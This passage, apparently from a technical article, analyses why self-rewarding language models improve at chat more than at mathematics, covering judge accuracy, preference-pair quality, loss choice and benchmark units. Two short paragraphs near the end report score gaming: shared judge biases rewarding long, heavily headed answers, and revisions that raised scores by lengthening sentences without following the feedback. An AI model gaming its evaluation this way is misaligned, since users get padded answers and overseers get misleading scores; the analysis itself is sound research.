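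| Qwen2.5-32B trained as a judge | 96.6% | 83.3% | 98.8% |

The three models not trained as judges did better on ordinary chat than on reasoning, which fits the pattern in self-rewarding, while the trained judge did slightly better on reasoning. All four did worst on the hard chat pairs, where the smallest model did no better than chance. Chat is easier to judge than reasoning only when the two answers differ in obvious ways, as the best and worst of several samples often do.

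The specially trained judge learned from 40,000 examples. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write judgements and used known labels to separate the right from the wrong, so the 11-point gain in reasoning depended on outside information. A model may also be worse at detecting its own mistakes than those of other models, because the reasoning that led it to a wrong answer tends to lead it to judge that answer correct.

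A judge's accuracy also depends on the task. Rashtchian and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter Gemma judge was far better at checking MATH solutions than puzzle solutions, while the 27-billion-parameter version reached 94% on MATH and 90% on the puzzles with the best instructions.

### How judging mistakes become uninformative pairs

A judge's accuracy doesn't by itself determine how good the preference pairs are. That also depends on how many of the answers are correct to begin with. Let $p$ be the share of correct answers, $a$ the share of correct answers the judge accepts and $b$ the share of wrong answers it accepts. If a program pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one at random, and each verdict is independent of the others, the share of pairs that put a correct answer above a wrong one is

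$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}\times\frac{(1-p)(1-b)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)(1-b)}$$

The left fraction is the chance that an accepted answer is correct, and the right one is the chance that a rejected answer is wrong. Take a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. The same judge produces very different training data on easy and hard problems:

| Correct answers | Correct above wrong | Both correct | Both wrong | Wrong above correct |
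|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | under 1% | 79% | 1% |
| 50% | 59% | 10% | 26% | 4% |
| 90% | 38% | 57% | 2% | 3% |

When half of the answers are correct, 59% of the pairs rank a correct answer above a wrong one. When only a tenth are correct, that figure falls to 20%, and 79% of the pairs compare two wrong answers. Reversed labels are rare throughout, so the main obstacle on hard problems is that most pairs contain no correct answer.

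It may matter less in chat that both answers in a pair are flawed. One of two flawed travel guides is usually clearer or more complete, and a label that captures this is useful. If two solutions to the pens problem end in £24 and £6, both wrong, DPO can only make one wrong answer more likely relative to the other. The preferred solution may still contain better reasoning, so such pairs aren't always worthless. But a judge of the same quality could plausibly produce steady progress in chat and very little in mathematics.

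Real judges can be much worse than the one in the example. In the sample of puzzle solutions, Gemma 3 4B accepted 52% of the correct ones and 42% of the wrong ones, so only 30% of its pairs would be right and 20% would be reversed. After a round of training on its own verdicts, it accepted 62% of the correct solutions and 18% of the wrong ones, which would make 53% of pairs right and 7% reversed. The judge improved along with the answers on these puzzles, though the sample is small.

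The 1-billion-parameter model accepted 32% of the correct solutions and 30% of the wrong ones. It initially solved 21% of puzzles with two or three people, the kind it trained on. At those rates, 62% of its pairs would compare two wrong solutions, and the rest would include almost as many reversed pairs as correctly ordered ones, which is consistent with its negligible gain.

Asking the judge repeatedly would solve most of the problem if its mistakes were random. Suppose the judge in the example gave 16 independent verdicts on each answer and accepted only answers with at least ten approvals. It would accept nearly all the correct answers and 6% of the wrong ones. Even if only a tenth of the answers were correct, about two thirds of the pairs would be right.

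Measurements by Rashtchian and colleagues suggest that a model mostly repeats its mistakes when it judges the same solution again. They compared single verdicts with a majority of three for two models, two tasks and four sets of instructions, and accuracy never changed by more than two points. With one set of instructions, Gemma 3 4B judged 80.6% of MATH solutions correctly with a single verdict and 81.7% with a majority of three. If its mistakes had been random, the majority would have reached 90%. A stricter threshold still helps, because it drops the solutions on which the verdicts are divided.

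The puzzles also provide the best comparison of self-judged and true labels, because the model, prompts and loss stayed the same. Self-judging produced about three fifths of the gain from true labels. In the safety experiments of Zhu and colleagues, a judge that kept training after a corrupted first round did far more damage than a frozen one. Better judging clearly helps. But after one round on the puzzles, true labels added only 5.9 points over self-judging, while the GSM8K results of Yuan and colleagues and of Pang and colleagues differ by 29 points. The puzzle figure doesn't carry over to another model and task, but it gives no reason to attribute the whole difference to the judge.

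### The mix of prompts

Training on chat can reduce a model's ability in mathematics even when the model does not judge its own answers. The clearest case is the online run by Lanchantin and colleagues, in which the model's score on Math500 fell by 12 points.

The evidence from GSM8K is weaker. The small drops in the original experiment and in Zhou and colleagues' run of ordinary self-rewarding could be due to chance, and in the SPIN experiment, DPO on pairs rated by GPT-4 raised a Mistral model's score by almost seven points. Preference training on general prompts can evidently raise or lower GSM8K scores, depending on the model and the data.

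The lack of mathematics prompts in the original experiment is a good explanation for why the score didn't rise, but the CREAM experiment showed that adding such prompts isn't enough. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* also showed this when it used the original whole-answer method to train on mathematics problems only, and its 7-billion-parameter model gained just 1.2 points on MATH.

Gemma 3 4B also gained much less from the open-ended problems of OpenThoughts3 than from the puzzles. For OpenThoughts3, Rashtchian and colleagues used the general-purpose judging instructions that had given the least accurate verdicts on MATH (80.6%, compared with 88.9% for the best instructions). The small gains on mathematics tests may therefore be partly due to the instructions rather than the open-ended problems.

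### Loss, unit judged and sampling

In an experiment by Pang and colleagues, plain DPO raised the GSM8K score by 6.2 points, and adding an NLL term to the loss increased the gain to 17.5 points with the same solutions and labels. Later experiments with better-prepared models or more recently generated answers found no such benefit from the term. The choice of loss can't explain why the original method helped chat and not mathematics, because both results came from the same plain DPO updates. Plain DPO could still have widened the gap if it works less well on solutions that share most of their text than on chat answers.

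Judging single steps raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH score by 3.8 points, compared with 1.2 for judging whole solutions. But the step judge also compared candidates instead of scoring them, and it was trained on judgments from OpenAI's o1. The extra 2.6 points could come from any of these changes. A single step is probably easier to judge than a whole solution, because it has fewer places where a mistake could go unnoticed.

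Training on fresh answers helped in both areas, and probably more in chat. Offline DPO achieved a little over half of the gain from online training on Math500, but on AlpacaEval 2 it achieved only about a quarter with GPT-4o as the judge and nearly half with GPT-4 Turbo. Training on old answers seems to limit chat at least as much as mathematics, so it is a poor explanation for why chat improved and reasoning didn't. The original loop also drew new answers for each of its two rounds.

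### Two kinds of score

The table's last two columns report gains in different units. A point on GSM8K is one more correct answer per hundred problems, while a point on AlpacaEval 2 is a slightly higher chance that a particular judge prefers the model's answers to a particular opponent's. Doubling a win rate from 10% to 20% therefore doesn't mean that twice as many answers are good.

The size of a chat gain also depends on the judge. Online DPO raised the Llama 3.1 model's AlpacaEval 2 score by 56 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and by 31 when GPT-4o was, although the answers came from the same two models in both cases. Grading against an answer key doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, but it can accept a correct number reached through faulty reasoning.

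Another problem arises when the judge that labels the training data has the same biases as the judge that grades the test. Pan and colleagues list the known biases of AI feedback as including a preference for a model's own writing and for answers in a particular position. Most model judges also favour longer answers to some degree. If both judges favour long answers with many headings, the loop trains the model to produce what the test rewards, whether or not users want it. In mathematics, such an answer gets no credit unless the final number is right.

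Scores on other tasks can also rise without the intended improvement. When Jiang and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which models revise their own sentences to include given keywords, the score rose with each revision, even though the revisions often did not follow the feedback and only made the sentences longer.

Measurement explains at most part of the difference. In the original experiment, human judges also clearly preferred the final model to the supervised baseline. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 graded both kinds of task on the same scale, chat still improved more than the technical categories. This comparison is rough because GPT-4 grades mathematics unreliably.

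### Whether stronger models close the gap

The difference between chat and reasoning may shrink as models improve. Song and colleagues found a larger relative gap in models with more pretraining, which means these models can learn more from their own verdicts. The strongest models in Jiang and colleagues' test also beat random choice most consistently, though usually by only a point or so. On RewardBench, the larger Llama model judged about 86% of reasoning pairs correctly, and the smaller one about 68%.

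The training results are consistent with this. On the puzzles, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with revision came within a point of the result with true labels. Rashtchian and colleagues conclude that larger models may have less need for known solutions, provided they have a good procedure for criticising themselves. They leave open whether the trend continues beyond 12 billion parameters.

A stronger model also makes fewer mistakes, and it may be unable to detect those that remain. In the earlier example, a judge with fixed acceptance rates produced fewer useful pairs when 90% of the answers were correct than when half were, because at 90% most pairs compared two correct answers. A model can therefore come close to the result with true labels simply because neither kind of label can improve it much further. This may partly explain the result for the 12-billion-parameter model.

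Developers also tend to give stronger models harder problems. A model that solves nine in ten GSM8K problems may solve only one in ten Olympiad problems. Most of its pairs would then again compare two wrong answers, unless its judging had improved just as much. Rashtchian and colleagues gave all their models the same puzzles. At the training difficulty, the 1-billion-parameter model started with 21% correct and the 12-billion-parameter model with 78%, so the results can't separate the benefit of a better judge from that of an easier task.
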